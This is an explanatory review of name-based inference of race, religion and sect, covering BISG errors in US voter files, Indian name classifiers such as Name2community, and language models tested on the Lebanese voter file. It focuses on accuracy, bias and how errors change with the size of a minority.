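Many Black and White Americans have the same surnames, largely because of slavery. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022) recount that enslavers imposed names on the people they held. People sold away from their families often kept those names, including Washington and Monroe, hoping their relatives could find them.

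A surname such as Johnson or Brown does little to distinguish Black from White people, so BISG relies mainly on the address. First names help because distinctively Black first names became popular after the 1960s, particularly among Black people in segregated neighbourhoods. First names therefore probably help less with older Black people and those in mostly White areas.

### Mixed ancestry and adoption

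A surname usually comes from one parent, so it reflects only part of a mixed family. If a woman has a Korean mother and takes the surname Miller from her White father, BISG will probably label her White, whether she reports being White, Asian or multiracial. If her father were the Korean parent and her surname were Kim, BISG would probably label her Asian.

BISG has a category for people of two or more races but rarely assigns anyone to it, because multiracial people are a small minority for almost every surname. This helps explain why the "Other" group has the highest error rate in North Carolina, even when predictions use full names.

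An adopted person's name may give no indication of their ancestry. A child born in Korea and adopted by a White family named Olsen will usually have the family's surname, a first name the family chose, and an address in the family's neighbourhood. The name and address then both suggest that the child is White, so extra name data would not correct the error. Voter files do not record parentage or adoption, so tests on those files cannot show how many errors arise this way. Surnames taken at marriage cause similar errors, mainly for women.

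### Groups too coarse for their names

The standard US categories combine communities with very different names. "Asian" includes people of Chinese, Indian, Korean and Filipino descent. Many Filipino Americans have Spanish surnames, which BISG treats as evidence that they are Hispanic. A model with a separate Filipino category could link those surnames to Filipino first names and neighbourhoods, but the census surname table has no such category.

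Even a correct label can hide differences between groups within the same category. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) reports that researchers have criticised BISG's categories for failing to show groups that experience distinct disparities. For example, if lenders approved most Indian American applicants and refused most Hmong American ones, the approval rate for "Asian" applicants would not be accurate for either group.

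### Surnames that cluster by place

BISG assumes that members of a group have the same mix of surnames wherever they live. Greengard and Gelman (2023) give a counterexample in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, but across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese.

To measure the effect of this assumption alone, they built BISG's surname and county tables from Florida's voter file, then used those tables to predict the race of the same voters. The tables described these voters exactly, so any error had to come from the assumption.

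The statewide totals were accurate. BISG overestimated the number of Hispanic voters by 1.9% and underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters by 0.6%. The county totals were much worse:

- BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties.
- It underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties, and by at least a quarter in 40% of them.

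The state totals came out right because overestimates in the remaining counties offset these shortfalls.

BISG can undercount Hispanic people in places where they are less likely than elsewhere in the state to have a distinctively Hispanic surname. Suppose that 90% of Hispanic people in a state have such a surname, but only 60% of those in one small county do, perhaps because more of them have a non-Hispanic father. The county has 1,000 residents, of whom 50 are Hispanic. BISG correctly counts the 30 who have a distinctive surname. The other 20 are among the 970 residents with other surnames. BISG applies the state's figure, which implies that only 10% of Hispanic residents have other surnames, so it gives each of the 970 a probability of about 0.5% of being Hispanic. Those probabilities add up to about five people, for a total of 35 instead of 50.

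Greengard and Gelman found that the errors correlated strongly with the county's population for many groups, but they did not investigate which features of a county cause the errors.

Their correction uses raking, a standard technique that adjusts the cells of a table until its totals match known figures. BISG first estimates how many voters of each race have each surname in each county. Raking then rescales the estimates to meet two conditions:

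- For each surname and county, the estimates for all races must add up to the number of voters with that surname in the county's voter file.
- For each race, the estimates for all surnames and counties must add up to the state's total for that race, which comes from a Census Bureau survey of voters.

Meeting one condition disturbs the other, so the algorithm alternates between them until both hold.

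Raking's adjustment for a surname and county is the same for every race, so it cancels out when BISG turns the scores into probabilities. That leaves one multiplier for each race, which applies to every voter in the state. If BISG overestimates the number of Asian voters statewide, for example, raking lowers every voter's score for Asian by the same factor.

Calibrating BISG can change its estimates substantially. *all the little decisions we have to make when developing public facing software* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of a person named Lee in Spokane County, Washington, where about 2% of residents are Asian. Standard BISG gives this person a 27% probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander and a 62% probability of being White. The calibrated version gives 11% and 76%. Washington does not publish voters' race, so its voter file cannot show which estimates are closer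 to the truth.

Voters state their race in Florida and North Carolina, so estimates can be checked there. Raking reduced the mean absolute error in the size of each county's racial groups from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. The test favoured raking somewhat, because Greengard and Gelman sampled the voters to match the survey that supplied the state totals.

Predictions for particular surnames in particular counties barely changed. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), the error fell from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida and rose from 0.382 to 0.383 in North Carolina. A statewide multiplier can correct a total, but it adds no information about which surnames a group has in a given county.

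### Minority voters in wealthy neighbourhoods

Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, tested whether BISG's errors vary with neighbourhood wealth. They applied BISG to the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, using each voter's surname, census tract and party registration, and assigned each voter the most probable label. They compared these labels with self-reported race, then plotted each group's error rate against the characteristics of the tract.

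They also tested a correction that feeds BISG's probabilities into a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The table shows the error rates with and without the correction.

| Error | Florida, BISG | Florida, with random forest | North Carolina, BISG | North Carolina, with random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White voters given another label | 6.7% | 8.2% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Black voters given another label | 33.5% | 23.1% | 34.1% | 27.1% |
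| Hispanic voters given another label | 15.1% | 14.1% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| Asian voters given another label | 47.5% | 47.6% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| "Other" voters given another label | 99.7% | 94.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Non-White voters labelled White | 24.7% | 18.9% | 31.6% | 25.5% |
| All voters given the wrong label | 15.1% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 14.8% |

BISG's error rate for Black voters rose steeply with the tract's median income, from close to 50% in tracts between $50,000 and $60,000 to nearly 100% in the wealthiest. Most of these errors classified Black voters as White. The rate rose less steeply for Hispanic voters. For Asian voters it stayed around 50% with no steady trend, and for White voters it was highest in the poorest tracts.

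The supplement to Argyle and Barber reports similar patterns for other measures of advantage. BISG was most likely to miss Black voters in areas with many graduates, many homeowners and large campaign donations per person. Their summary describes minority voters in politically active areas as among the most likely to be labelled White. For Black voters, the evidence for that claim comes from donations, because the error rate was not significantly related to how likely they were to vote, although it was for the other three groups.

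BISG misclassifies some people because it uses their neighbourhood as evidence. For an invented surname that is 60% White and 35% Black nationally, the formula multiplies the White share of a neighbourhood by 60 / 57.8, or 1.04, and the Black share by 35 / 12.1, or 2.89, where the divisors are each group's percentage of the national population. This example omits the other groups for simplicity.

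| Neighbourhood | White score | Black score | Probability of being Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% White, 60% Black | 31.1 | 173.6 | 85% |
| 85% White, 5% Black | 88.2 | 14.5 | 14% |

Two Black people with this surname get different labels if one lives in the first neighbourhood and the other in the second. If an area has only Black and White residents, BISG labels everyone with this surname White unless at least 26% of the residents are Black. Wealthy tracts tend to have few Black residents, so BISG misses most of the Black people who live there.

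The supplement supports this explanation. Where a group made up less than 20% of a tract, BISG often mislabelled more than 65% of its members, especially among Black and White voters, who share many surnames. The same pattern also explains why White voters had the highest error rate in poor tracts, where they are more often a local minority.

As a result, the people BISG labels Black are not typical of Black voters. In North Carolina, Argyle and Barber compared them with voters who had reported being Black:

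| Measure | Self-reported Black voters | Voters BISG labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| Median income of the tract | $48,435 | $41,193 |
| Median home value | $164,471 | $146,829 |
| Share living where another group is the largest | 57.7% | 32.7% |
| Share of all campaign donors | 12.3% | 8.8% |
| Turnout in 2016 | 58.6% | 38.7% |

BISG therefore made Black voters look poorer and more segregated than they were. The turnout figure is low because Argyle and Barber divided the number of voters labelled Black by the census count of Black citizens of voting age, so every Black voter BISG missed counted as a nonvoter.

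The random forest reduces the problem by adding the voter's party, sex, age and donations, and the income and racial make-up of the neighbourhood. Its training also gives extra weight to small groups. Argyle and Barber trained it on 80% of Florida's voters and tested it on the rest and on North Carolina. Where the median income was between $80,000 and $100,000, it cut the error rate for Black voters by nearly half. It mislabelled slightly more White voters and did not reduce errors for Asian voters.

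The correction requires training data with self-reported race, and it assumes that the relationships found in one state hold in another. It also uses party and donations to infer race, so its labels are unsuitable for comparing party or donations across racial groups.

Newer methods get more information from the name itself. Dasanaike and Imai tested whether their embedding methods weaken the income pattern, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a person belongs to a group and the true value (1 for members, 0 for everyone else). Among voters whose surnames are missing from the census table, standard BISG had the largest errors for Black and Hispanic voters in the wealthiest tracts and for White voters in the poorest. The full-name embedding had the smallest errors at every income level and made the pattern much weaker.

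Dasanaike and Imai attribute the pattern Argyle and Barber found largely to BISG's use of national averages for surnames missing from the census list, but these surnames are unlikely to explain most of it. The explanation may hold for the voters with unlisted surnames whom they examined, but those voters are only about 12% of their sample. The other 88% have listed surnames, including common ones such as Johnson and Brown, for which BISG uses the real census figures. Dasanaike and Imai report only modest gains from applying the full-name embedding to these voters.

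### Scholars whose names miss the threshold

Some studies assign people to a group only if the probability that they belong to it, based on their names, passes a threshold such as 90%, and drop everyone else. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this approach on about 1.6 million US-based first authors of scientific articles. They took the racial make-up of surnames from the 2010 Census and that of first names from mortgage applications.

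Self-reported race was not available for these authors, so the results were compared with a fractional count, which adds up the group probabilities for each author's surname. Every method with a 90% threshold severely undercounted Black authors relative to this count. Most thresholds also overcounted White authors, although very high ones overcounted Asian authors instead.

Thresholds undercount Black scholars because groups differ in how distinctive their names are. Few surnames are at least 90% Black, so most Black scholars do not pass a 90% threshold for Black, and those with one of the many surnames that are at least 90% White count as White. Lowering the threshold to 70% does not solve the problem, because a surname that is 75% White and 25% Black then passes the threshold for White, and every Black scholar with that name is labeled White.

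The first-name data came from mortgage applicants, which made misclassification worse. White people were 82.6% of the applicants but 66.1% of the population in the census surname data, while Black people were 4.2% of the applicants and 12.4% of that population. First names therefore looked more typical of White people than they are. Kozlowski and colleagues advise against using these first-name data unless the people in the study resemble mortgage applicants.

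The fractional count assumes that scholars with a given surname have the same racial make-up as everyone else with that surname. If Black people are less likely than White people with the same surname to become scholars, the fractional count overestimates the number of Black authors and exaggerates the undercount. The direction of the result is still credible, because the CFPB found a similar undercount among mortgage applicants who had reported their race.

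Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals between 2015 and 2020. For 19,924 scholars, they compared self-reports with the output of four tools that infer race or ethnicity and four that infer gender. The tools made substantially more errors for some scholars than for others, and the error rates varied with the scholars' other demographic traits.

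Lockhart and colleagues argue that these errors have ethical as well as empirical consequences. They call the errors misrecognition, because the tool assigns people identities they do not claim. On this view, a university that counts a Black economist named Johnson as White in a diversity report has wronged that person, even if another error makes the total correct. The unequal error rates add a second wrong, since some groups are misrecognized much more often than others.

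*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) examines the use of names in language-processing research. It considers harms to individuals, harms to groups and representational harms, which concern how people are portrayed. Three of its authors are trans and expect that common inference tools could not interpret their names.

### When estimates for groups can tolerate individual errors

Supporters of name-based inference reply that a study of groups does not need to classify every person correctly. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers researchers' origins from their names to describe whole communities, and acknowledges that this does not recover the ethnicity the researchers would report. Critics accept much of this argument. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend using inferred race to study groups, but never treating it as an individual's trait. *What's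 in a Name?*, a post about the survey of scholars, also states that inference works better for groups than for individuals.

The estimated size of a group can be right even when individuals are misclassified, provided the errors cancel out. Calibrated probabilities add up to the right total even if they can't be used to identify the group's members.

When each person is assigned to a single group, the errors cancel out only if a group gains as many people by mistake as it loses. This is unlikely when its members are much harder to identify than everyone else. In North Carolina, BISG missed 34.1% of Black voters and labelled 5.1% of other voters Black. Together these errors lower the estimated Black share of the electorate from 23% to about 19%.

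Probabilities can also fail if they aren't calibrated for the people in the study and for each area it reports on. In the Florida test, BISG's probabilities gave a Hispanic total within 2% of the truth for the state, but the county totals were too low by at least a quarter in nearly half of the counties. Comparing outcomes between groups is even harder, because the errors may be related to the outcome, as they are to income.

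Accurate group totals do not protect individuals when someone acts on their inferred group. If a journal uses inferred race to choose reviewers, for example, it may pass over a scholar because of a wrong label, even if its totals are accurate. Similarly, if a researcher publishes a list of named people with their inferred races, the list misrepresents anyone who is labeled wrongly. Publishing only totals avoids most of that harm, but a total that undercounts a group still misrepresents the group.

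## What names reveal about religion in South Asia and Lebanon

Name-based inference is less reliable where two groups share surnames, as Black and White Americans often do. Hindus and Muslims in north India share few names, so a name there usually shows which of the two religions a person belongs to. Names are much less useful for telling whether an Indian is Hindu, Jain or Sikh, or which church a Lebanese Christian belongs to.

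### Why Muslim and Hindu names differ

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi trace the difference to language and religious custom. Muslim names in South Asia mostly come from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while Hindu names come from Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages of the south. Islamic guidelines in the region recommend Arabic names from the Quran and advise against names that resemble Hindu ones. Interfaith marriage and conversion are also rare. In a Pew Research Center survey of 2019–2020, fewer than 1% of marriages in India crossed religious lines, and 98% of respondents still followed the religion they grew up in.

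People can easily classify these names by religion. Two annotators independently labelled 20,000 household heads in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, as Muslim or non-Muslim, using only the name of the household head and that of a parent or spouse. They agreed in 99.91% of cases. For another 1,000 people who had stated their religion in a survey, manual labels were correct in 99.2% of cases.

Software also identifies Muslims in India more accurately than Black voters in North Carolina. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi trained one type of neural network to sort North Carolina voters into five racial groups and Indians into six religions. The North Carolina version identified 72% of the Black voters, and 66% of the people it labelled Black were Black. The Indian version identified 95% of the Muslims, and 90% of its Muslim labels were correct, even though the North Carolina version also used the racial make-up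 of each voter's ZIP code.

### Susewind's dictionary algorithm

Researchers used to classify Indian names by hand, which is too slow for an electoral roll. In 2015 the political anthropologist Raphael Susewind published Name2community, an algorithm that looks up each part of a name in a reference list.

The list came from a website for parents choosing a baby's name. It gave the religion and gender of about 23,000 given names, but for most of its 4,200 surnames it gave only a region. Susewind therefore searched for those surnames on a matrimonial website, and assigned a surname to a religion if it appeared in that community's advertisements at least twice as often as in any other's. The finished list records which religions use a name, but not how many people in each religion have it.

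The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. It splits the name into parts and tries to tell given names from surnames.
2. It looks up each part twice, once by spelling and once by sound, so that Chowdhury and Chaudry count as the same name. If it finds nothing, it widens the search, for example by looking for a given name among the surnames.
3. It calculates a certainty index for each part and each religion.
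4. It combines the indices of all the parts and picks the religion with the highest result.

The certainty index starts from the matches that point to *other* religions:

certainty = 1 − (share of spelling matches for other religions) × (share of sound matches for other religions)

Suppose a name part has ten matches by spelling, eight Muslim and two Hindu, and twenty by sound, twelve Muslim and eight Hindu. The certainty index is then 0.92 for Muslim (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) and 0.52 for Hindu (1 − 0.8 × 0.6). The algorithm also multiplies each index by two quality factors, which are lower when the part of the list it searched contains many ambiguous names.

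The two indices in this example add up to more than 1, so they only rank the religions and are not group probabilities. Susewind's own example is an invented person called Mohammad Ram Lal Yadav. The name scores 0.33 for Hindu and only 0.14 for Muslim because its three other parts outweigh Mohammad. It also scores 0.17 for Parsi and 0.03 for Christian.

Susewind tested the algorithm on three lists from Uttar Pradesh: 10,249 pilgrims to Mecca, 2,305 students admitted to Lucknow University under a quota for Scheduled Castes, and 6,752 candidates in state elections. Scheduled Castes is the official term for Dalits, communities once treated as untouchable. Only Muslims may make the pilgrimage, and the quota excludes them, so for the first two groups a person's list shows whether they are Muslim, independently of their name. Another researcher had classified the candidates by hand. Susewind duplicated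 randomly chosen non-Muslim names until the proportion of Muslims matched that of the state's population.

The algorithm had a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 99% and a positive predictive value of 95%, after Susewind discarded the 5% of names it could not classify. The lists may have made the task easier than usual because, as Susewind acknowledges, Muslims who go on pilgrimage may be more pious and richer than others, and so have more recognisably Islamic names.

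The algorithm did worse on a broader population. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave it one name per person, it could classify 65% of people in a national rural survey and 57% of household heads in Uttar Pradesh. Among those it could classify, it correctly identified 86% and 83% of the Muslims, respectively. The weaker results are partly due to 60% of the household heads being listed by first name only. The algorithm also took more than eight hours to process 11,543 names, while letter-based classifiers took less than half a second.

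### Learning from letters and relatives

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi replaced the dictionary with classifiers that use letter patterns in names. They trained the classifiers on the Rural Economic and Demographic Survey, which in 2006 recorded the religion of more than 115,000 households in 17 states, along with the names of the respondent and a parent or spouse. About 84% of respondents were Hindu and 9% were Muslim. Training used 80% of the records, and tuning and testing used 10% each.

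They compared three classifiers. Logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM) both assign weights to the short letter sequences in a name, while a convolutional neural network learns which patterns to use. The table gives the percentage of Muslims each method found (sensitivity) and the percentage of its Muslim labels that were correct (positive predictive value). The figures for Name2community cover only the people it could classify.

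| Method | Survey: Muslims found | Survey: Muslim labels correct | Uttar Pradesh: Muslims found | Uttar Pradesh: Muslim labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person's name only** | | | | |
| Name2community | 85.8% | 90.1% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Logistic regression | 93.5% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| SVM | 94.1% | 90.2% | 88.0% | 82.7% |
| Neural network | 90.4% | 94.6% | 78.0% | 90.2% |
| **With parent's or spouse's name** | | | | |
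| Name2community | 87.4% | 91.7% | 85.7% | 92.5% |
| Logistic regression | 95.6% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| SVM | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 96.7% | 82.5% | 98.4% |

A relative's name helps because close relatives nearly always share a religion. It helps most in Uttar Pradesh, where many people have no recorded surname. Adding the relative's name there cut the share of Muslims that the SVM missed from 12% to 6%, and the share of its Muslim labels that were wrong from 17% to 6%.

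Adding a relative's name especially helps to classify women, who made up only about 10% of the people in the training data. From a single name, the SVM identified 89% of the Muslim women in the survey and 79% of those in Uttar Pradesh. With a relative's name, it identified 96% and 93%, about the same as for men and women combined.

The survey test set records the religion people stated, though some may have hidden their real religion for fear of persecution. The Uttar Pradesh test set records what annotators inferred from the same names the classifiers were given. If a Muslim there has a typically Hindu name, the annotators probably labelled that person non-Muslim, and a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

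Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the neural network's output, to calculate how much each letter contributed to it. F, Q and Z counted most towards Muslim, and X, V and P towards non-Muslim. This fits the languages' histories, as Sanskrit lacks the sounds usually written F, Q and Z, and Classical Arabic lacks those written P and V.

The network also associated longer letter sequences with religion. It linked "uddin", an Arabic ending that means "of the faith", to Muslims, and "pr" at the start of a name, a Sanskrit prefix that strengthens the word after it, to non-Muslims. The letter D indicated a Muslim name in "uddin" but a non-Muslim name in "dev", the Sanskrit for god. The network therefore detects the linguistic origin of a name, which is only a proxy for religion.

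### What an accuracy near 98% can hide

Pranaam, a software package trained on land records from the state of Bihar, also separates Muslims from everyone else. Because only about 14% of Indians are Muslim, a tool of this kind can be 98% accurate and still miss about one Muslim in seven, if all its errors are Muslims classified as non-Muslim.

Two versions of the neural network show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. The first treats the two relatives' names as one long name, while the second scores each name separately and then combines the scores. The counts below follow from the rates that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi report for the 20,000 household heads in Uttar Pradesh.

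| | Names joined | Names scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| Muslims labelled non-Muslim (of 2,663) | 466 | 60 |
| Non-Muslims labelled Muslim (of 17,337) | 36 | 454 |
| Estimated Muslim share (true share 13.3%) | 11.2% | 15.3% |

The two versions are almost equally accurate, but the first undercounts Muslims and the second overcounts them.

A tool trained in one state may also do worse in another. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly sorted 75% of people in Bihar's land records into four caste categories, but only 58% of village heads in Rajasthan. Many people in Bihar have a caste surname, such as Paswan, while names in Rajasthan seem to have fewer consistent caste markers. Predictions of religion may depend less on such regional naming habits, but a test within Bihar cannot establish that.

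### Jains, Sikhs, Buddhists and Christians

Separating Muslims from non-Muslims is the easiest version of the task because all the religions with Indic names count as non-Muslim. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also trained an SVM to distinguish six religions. The table shows its results for 17,207 people in the survey, each classified from their own name and a relative's.

| Stated religion | People | Labelled correctly | Labelled Hindu | Labels for this religion that were correct |
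|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 14,540 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 96.0% | 3.8% | 96.5% |
| Sikh | 551 | 85.7% | 11.6% | 83.7% |
| Christian | 421 | 69.1% | 29.7% | 89.0% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 71.2% | 28.8% | 92.9% |
| Jain | 52 | 48.1% | 51.9% | 78.1% |

The SVM was 97.2% accurate overall, but it missed almost a third of the Christians and just over half of the Jains. It misclassified 320 minority members, 297 of them as Hindu. The figures for Jains and Buddhists are imprecise because the test included so few of them.

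The Jain result is unsurprising because Jain, Sikh and Buddhist names have the same linguistic roots as Hindu ones. In Susewind's reference list, 52% of Jain names and 26% of Sikh names were also Hindu names. Sikhs are easier to identify than Jains, but some are missed and some Hindus are wrongly labelled Sikh. Using one name, the SVM labelled 243 Hindus as Sikh, about a third of all its Sikh labels. Adding a relative's name reduced the number of Hindus labelled Sikh to 89.

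Errors this large can disappear from national totals. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Gemini classified names from India's voter rolls, and its estimate of each religion's share of the population differed from the census by only 0.3 percentage points on average. But even small differences are large relative to the size of small groups. Gemini put Buddhists at 0.2% of the population, compared with 0.7% in the census, and Sikhs at 2.2%, compared with 1.7%. GPT-4o put Christians at 0.8%, about a third of their census share of 2.3%.

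### Names that blur or hide religion

Indian Christians are hard to identify by name partly because many families kept their names when they converted. *Juliet Got It Wrong* (Joshi, 2015) describes how some converts in the Himalayan region of Kumaon took new names between about 1850 and 1930, while others kept their old ones. Recent converts make up only 0.4% of adults in the Pew survey, but the children and grandchildren of earlier converts can have Hindu names too.

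Joseph (2026), in *Exploring the Sociolinguistic Dynamics of Naming Motivations among Telugu Catholics*, asked 173 Catholics from south India's Telugu-speaking community why they and their relatives had their names. Some families named children after Hindu ancestors. Some adult converts kept their names so that their official records would match, and some upper-caste families used Hindu names out of pride in their caste.

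Some Dalit Christians also use Hindu names to conceal their religion so that they can keep access to government jobs. India reserves some of these jobs for Dalits, and Dalits who are known to be Christian are likely to lose access to them. People who conceal their religion from officials may also conceal it in a survey. A test based on survey answers would then count "Hindu" as their correct label and understate the number of Christians missed. Joseph found participants through parish priests, so the results of that survey can't be used to estimate how common each motive is.

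Some names belong to more than one community. In *Secularism's Names*, Copeman gives the example of the Meo, a north Indian community with names such as Ram Khan, which pairs the name of a Hindu god with a typically Muslim surname. Hindus and Muslims both use the surname Chaudhary. Such names give an algorithm little evidence for choosing one religion, and a relative's name may be just as ambiguous.

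Other people choose names to defeat classification. Copeman studied Indian rationalists and atheists who do this by removing clues or by combining clues from several religions. Tarksheel, a rationalist organisation in Punjab, requires its members to drop their caste surnames. The revolutionary Udham Singh took the name Ram Mohammad Singh Azad, which joins Hindu, Muslim and Sikh names to a word for "free". Fashion can have a similar effect. A Hindu couple in Delhi called their baby Zyaan, which has Arabic roots and begins with Z, one of the letters that the neural network associated most strongly with Muslims.

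Discrimination is one motive for such choices. Copeman cites an experiment by Thorat and Attewell in which Indian employers replied less often to equally qualified applicants with Dalit or Muslim names. If a Muslim avoids this discrimination by using an ambiguous name, an algorithm may label them Hindu. The Muslims it identifies would then be those most exposed to discrimination, which could make the average gap between Hindus and Muslims look larger than it is.

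### Sects in the Lebanese voter file

Lebanon allocates seats in parliament by religious sect, and its voter file records the sect of nearly all of its 3.7 million voters. Researchers can use the file to test name-based inference on groups that mostly share a language. The file is hard to find online, so language models are less likely to have memorised it.

For *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike sampled 500 voters from each of Lebanon's seven largest sects and gave six language models each voter's name and region. Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the correct sect for 66.5% of the voters, and the other five models did so for between 45% and 56%. The sample gives each sect equal weight. Because Gemini did well on the two largest sects, its accuracy on a typical group of Lebanese voters would be higher, about 74%.

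The table shows results for two of the models alongside evidence from *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) on how distinctive each sect's surnames are. For the paper's list-powered BISG, Gemini wrote a list of up to 1,000 typical surnames for each sect. The last column shows the percentage of voters with a surname on a sect's list who belong to that sect.

| Sect | Share of voters | Gemini 3.0 Flash: correct | GPT-4o: correct | Voters with a listed surname who belong to the sect |
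|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 2.4% | 97.2% | 95.6% | 77% |
| Shia | 29.9% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 48% |
| Sunni | 27.1% | 77.4% | 51.4% | 35% |
| Maronite | 19.8% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 37% |
| Druze | 5.5% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 11% |
| Greek Orthodox | 7.0% | 43.2% | 31.4% | 11% |
| Greek Catholic | 4.9% | 34.2% | 6.0% | 8% |

The last column helps explain why the models fail on Greek Catholics. A voter with a surname on the Greek Catholic list has an 8% chance of being Greek Catholic, barely more than the 4.9% for any voter. An Armenian surname raises the chance of being Armenian Orthodox from 2.4% to 77%.

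In Lebanon, 57% of voters have a surname on more than one sect's list, even though families tend to marry within their sect, which should keep surnames distinct. Chasalow and colleagues attribute the surnames that the smaller Arabic-speaking Christian sects share with their larger neighbours to their common Levantine Arabic ancestry. A model will usually do better to classify a name shared by Maronites and Greek Catholics as Maronite, since there are four times as many Maronites.

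The Armenian result is weaker than it looks because the sample covered only the seven largest sects. It left out Lebanon's Armenian Catholics and Armenian Protestants, who also have Armenian names, so a model could label every Armenian name Armenian Orthodox without making an error. List-powered BISG, which covered the whole electorate, gave some voters a probability of about 98% of being Armenian Orthodox, but only 75% of them were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants.

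List-powered BISG also uses the voter's town or village. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, so Chasalow and colleagues had to calculate each locality's sectarian make-up from the sects recorded in the voter file. A researcher without those records could not do this. They measured how well the method ranks voters (average precision), so their scores are not comparable with the percentages above. The method scored above 0.94 for Sunni, Shia and Druze voters, 0.73 for Armenian Orthodox, 0.64 for Greek Orthodox and 0.55 for Greek Catholics.

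Much of that performance comes from the address. Most Lebanese towns and villages are overwhelmingly of one sect, so the locality is often enough to identify a voter's sect. Druze surnames are not distinctive, and Gemini, which was given the region but not the locality, missed almost half of the Druze voters. For Shia voters, surnames added little to what the locality already showed.

Names are more useful for inferring sect where sects live side by side. In the 43% of localities where no sect makes up more than 90% of voters, adding surnames raised average precision by 0.26 for Armenian Orthodox voters but by only 0.05 for Greek Catholics.

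## How errors change with the minority share

Muslims make up about 14% of India's population. If a tool recognised the names of a much smaller minority just as well, a larger proportion of its minority labels would be wrong, because there would be more non-members to mislabel for each member.

### Predictive value and the apparent share

Let *p* be the minority share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The people whom a method labels as members are a mixture of true members, who make up *Se* × *p* of the population, and mislabelled non-members, who make up (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*). Their sum is the apparent share, the minority share an analyst would get by counting labels:

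apparent share = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Positive predictive value is the part of that sum that comes from true members:

positive predictive value = (*Se* × *p*) ÷ apparent share

The table applies these formulas to a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. These rates are close to those of the name-recognition software used in *Breast and bowel cancer screening uptake patterns over 15 years*, which had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97% for South Asian names in Britain. The counts are per 10,000 people.

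| True minority share | Members labelled correctly | Non-members labelled as members | Positive predictive value | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% | 48.5% |
| 14% | 1,330 | 172 | 89% | 15.0% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% | 2.9% |

From the first row to the last, the number of people wrongly labelled as members doubles, while the number correctly labelled falls by a factor of 50. At a true share of 1%, two thirds of the people labelled as members are not members, and the estimated share is nearly three times the true one.

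The classifier overcounts small minorities and undercounts large ones. The count is right when the members it misses, (1 − *Se*) × *p*, equal the non-members it wrongly includes, (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the share at which this happens:

break-even share = (1 − *Sp*) ÷ [(1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*)]

Here that is 2 / (2 + 5), or about 29%. 5% of the labels are still wrong, but the errors cancel out in the total.

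Even in a town with no minority residents, this classifier would label 2% of people as members. This makes places with small minorities look more alike than they are. A town with a 14% minority has 14 times the share of a town with 1%, but its apparent share is only five times as large.

### Overcounting with surname lists

Nam Pehchan, a British program that identifies South Asian names, produced this overcount in real records. *An assessment of the Nam Pehchan computer program* (Cummins, Winter and colleagues, 1999) tested it on 356,555 cases from four English cancer registries. The program labelled 5,506 cases South Asian. People who inspected the names rejected 2,024 of those labels and found 363 South Asian names the program had missed. The corrected count was 3,845, or 1.08% of cases, so the program's figure of 1.54% was 43% too high. Its specificity was 99.4%, but its positive predictive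 value was only 63%.

*Comparative levels and time trends in blood pressure, total cholesterol* reports a similar result from a heart-risk screening programme in the UK, where the software labelled 1.8% of participants South Asian and inspectors accepted 69% of those names. Both tests compare the software's labels with human judgements of the same names, so they do not measure how often the labels or the judgements match self-reported ethnicity.

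The effect is stronger for very small groups. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum (2000), in *Asian American ethnic identification by surname*, compiled surname lists for six Asian American groups from Social Security records. Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health*, applied five of the lists to everyone with complete records in the California censuses of 1920, 1930 and 1940, and compared the results with the race that census enumerators recorded. Every list had a specificity above 99% in every year, but positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 99%.

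| Group and year | People the census recorded | People with a listed surname | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 1920 | 66,032 | 35,695 | 51% | 94% |
| Korean, 1920 | 481 | 1,358 | 44% | 16% |
| Filipino, 1920 | 1,619 | 1,262 | 10% | 13% |
| Filipino, 1930 | 21,099 | 6,346 | 21% | 68% |

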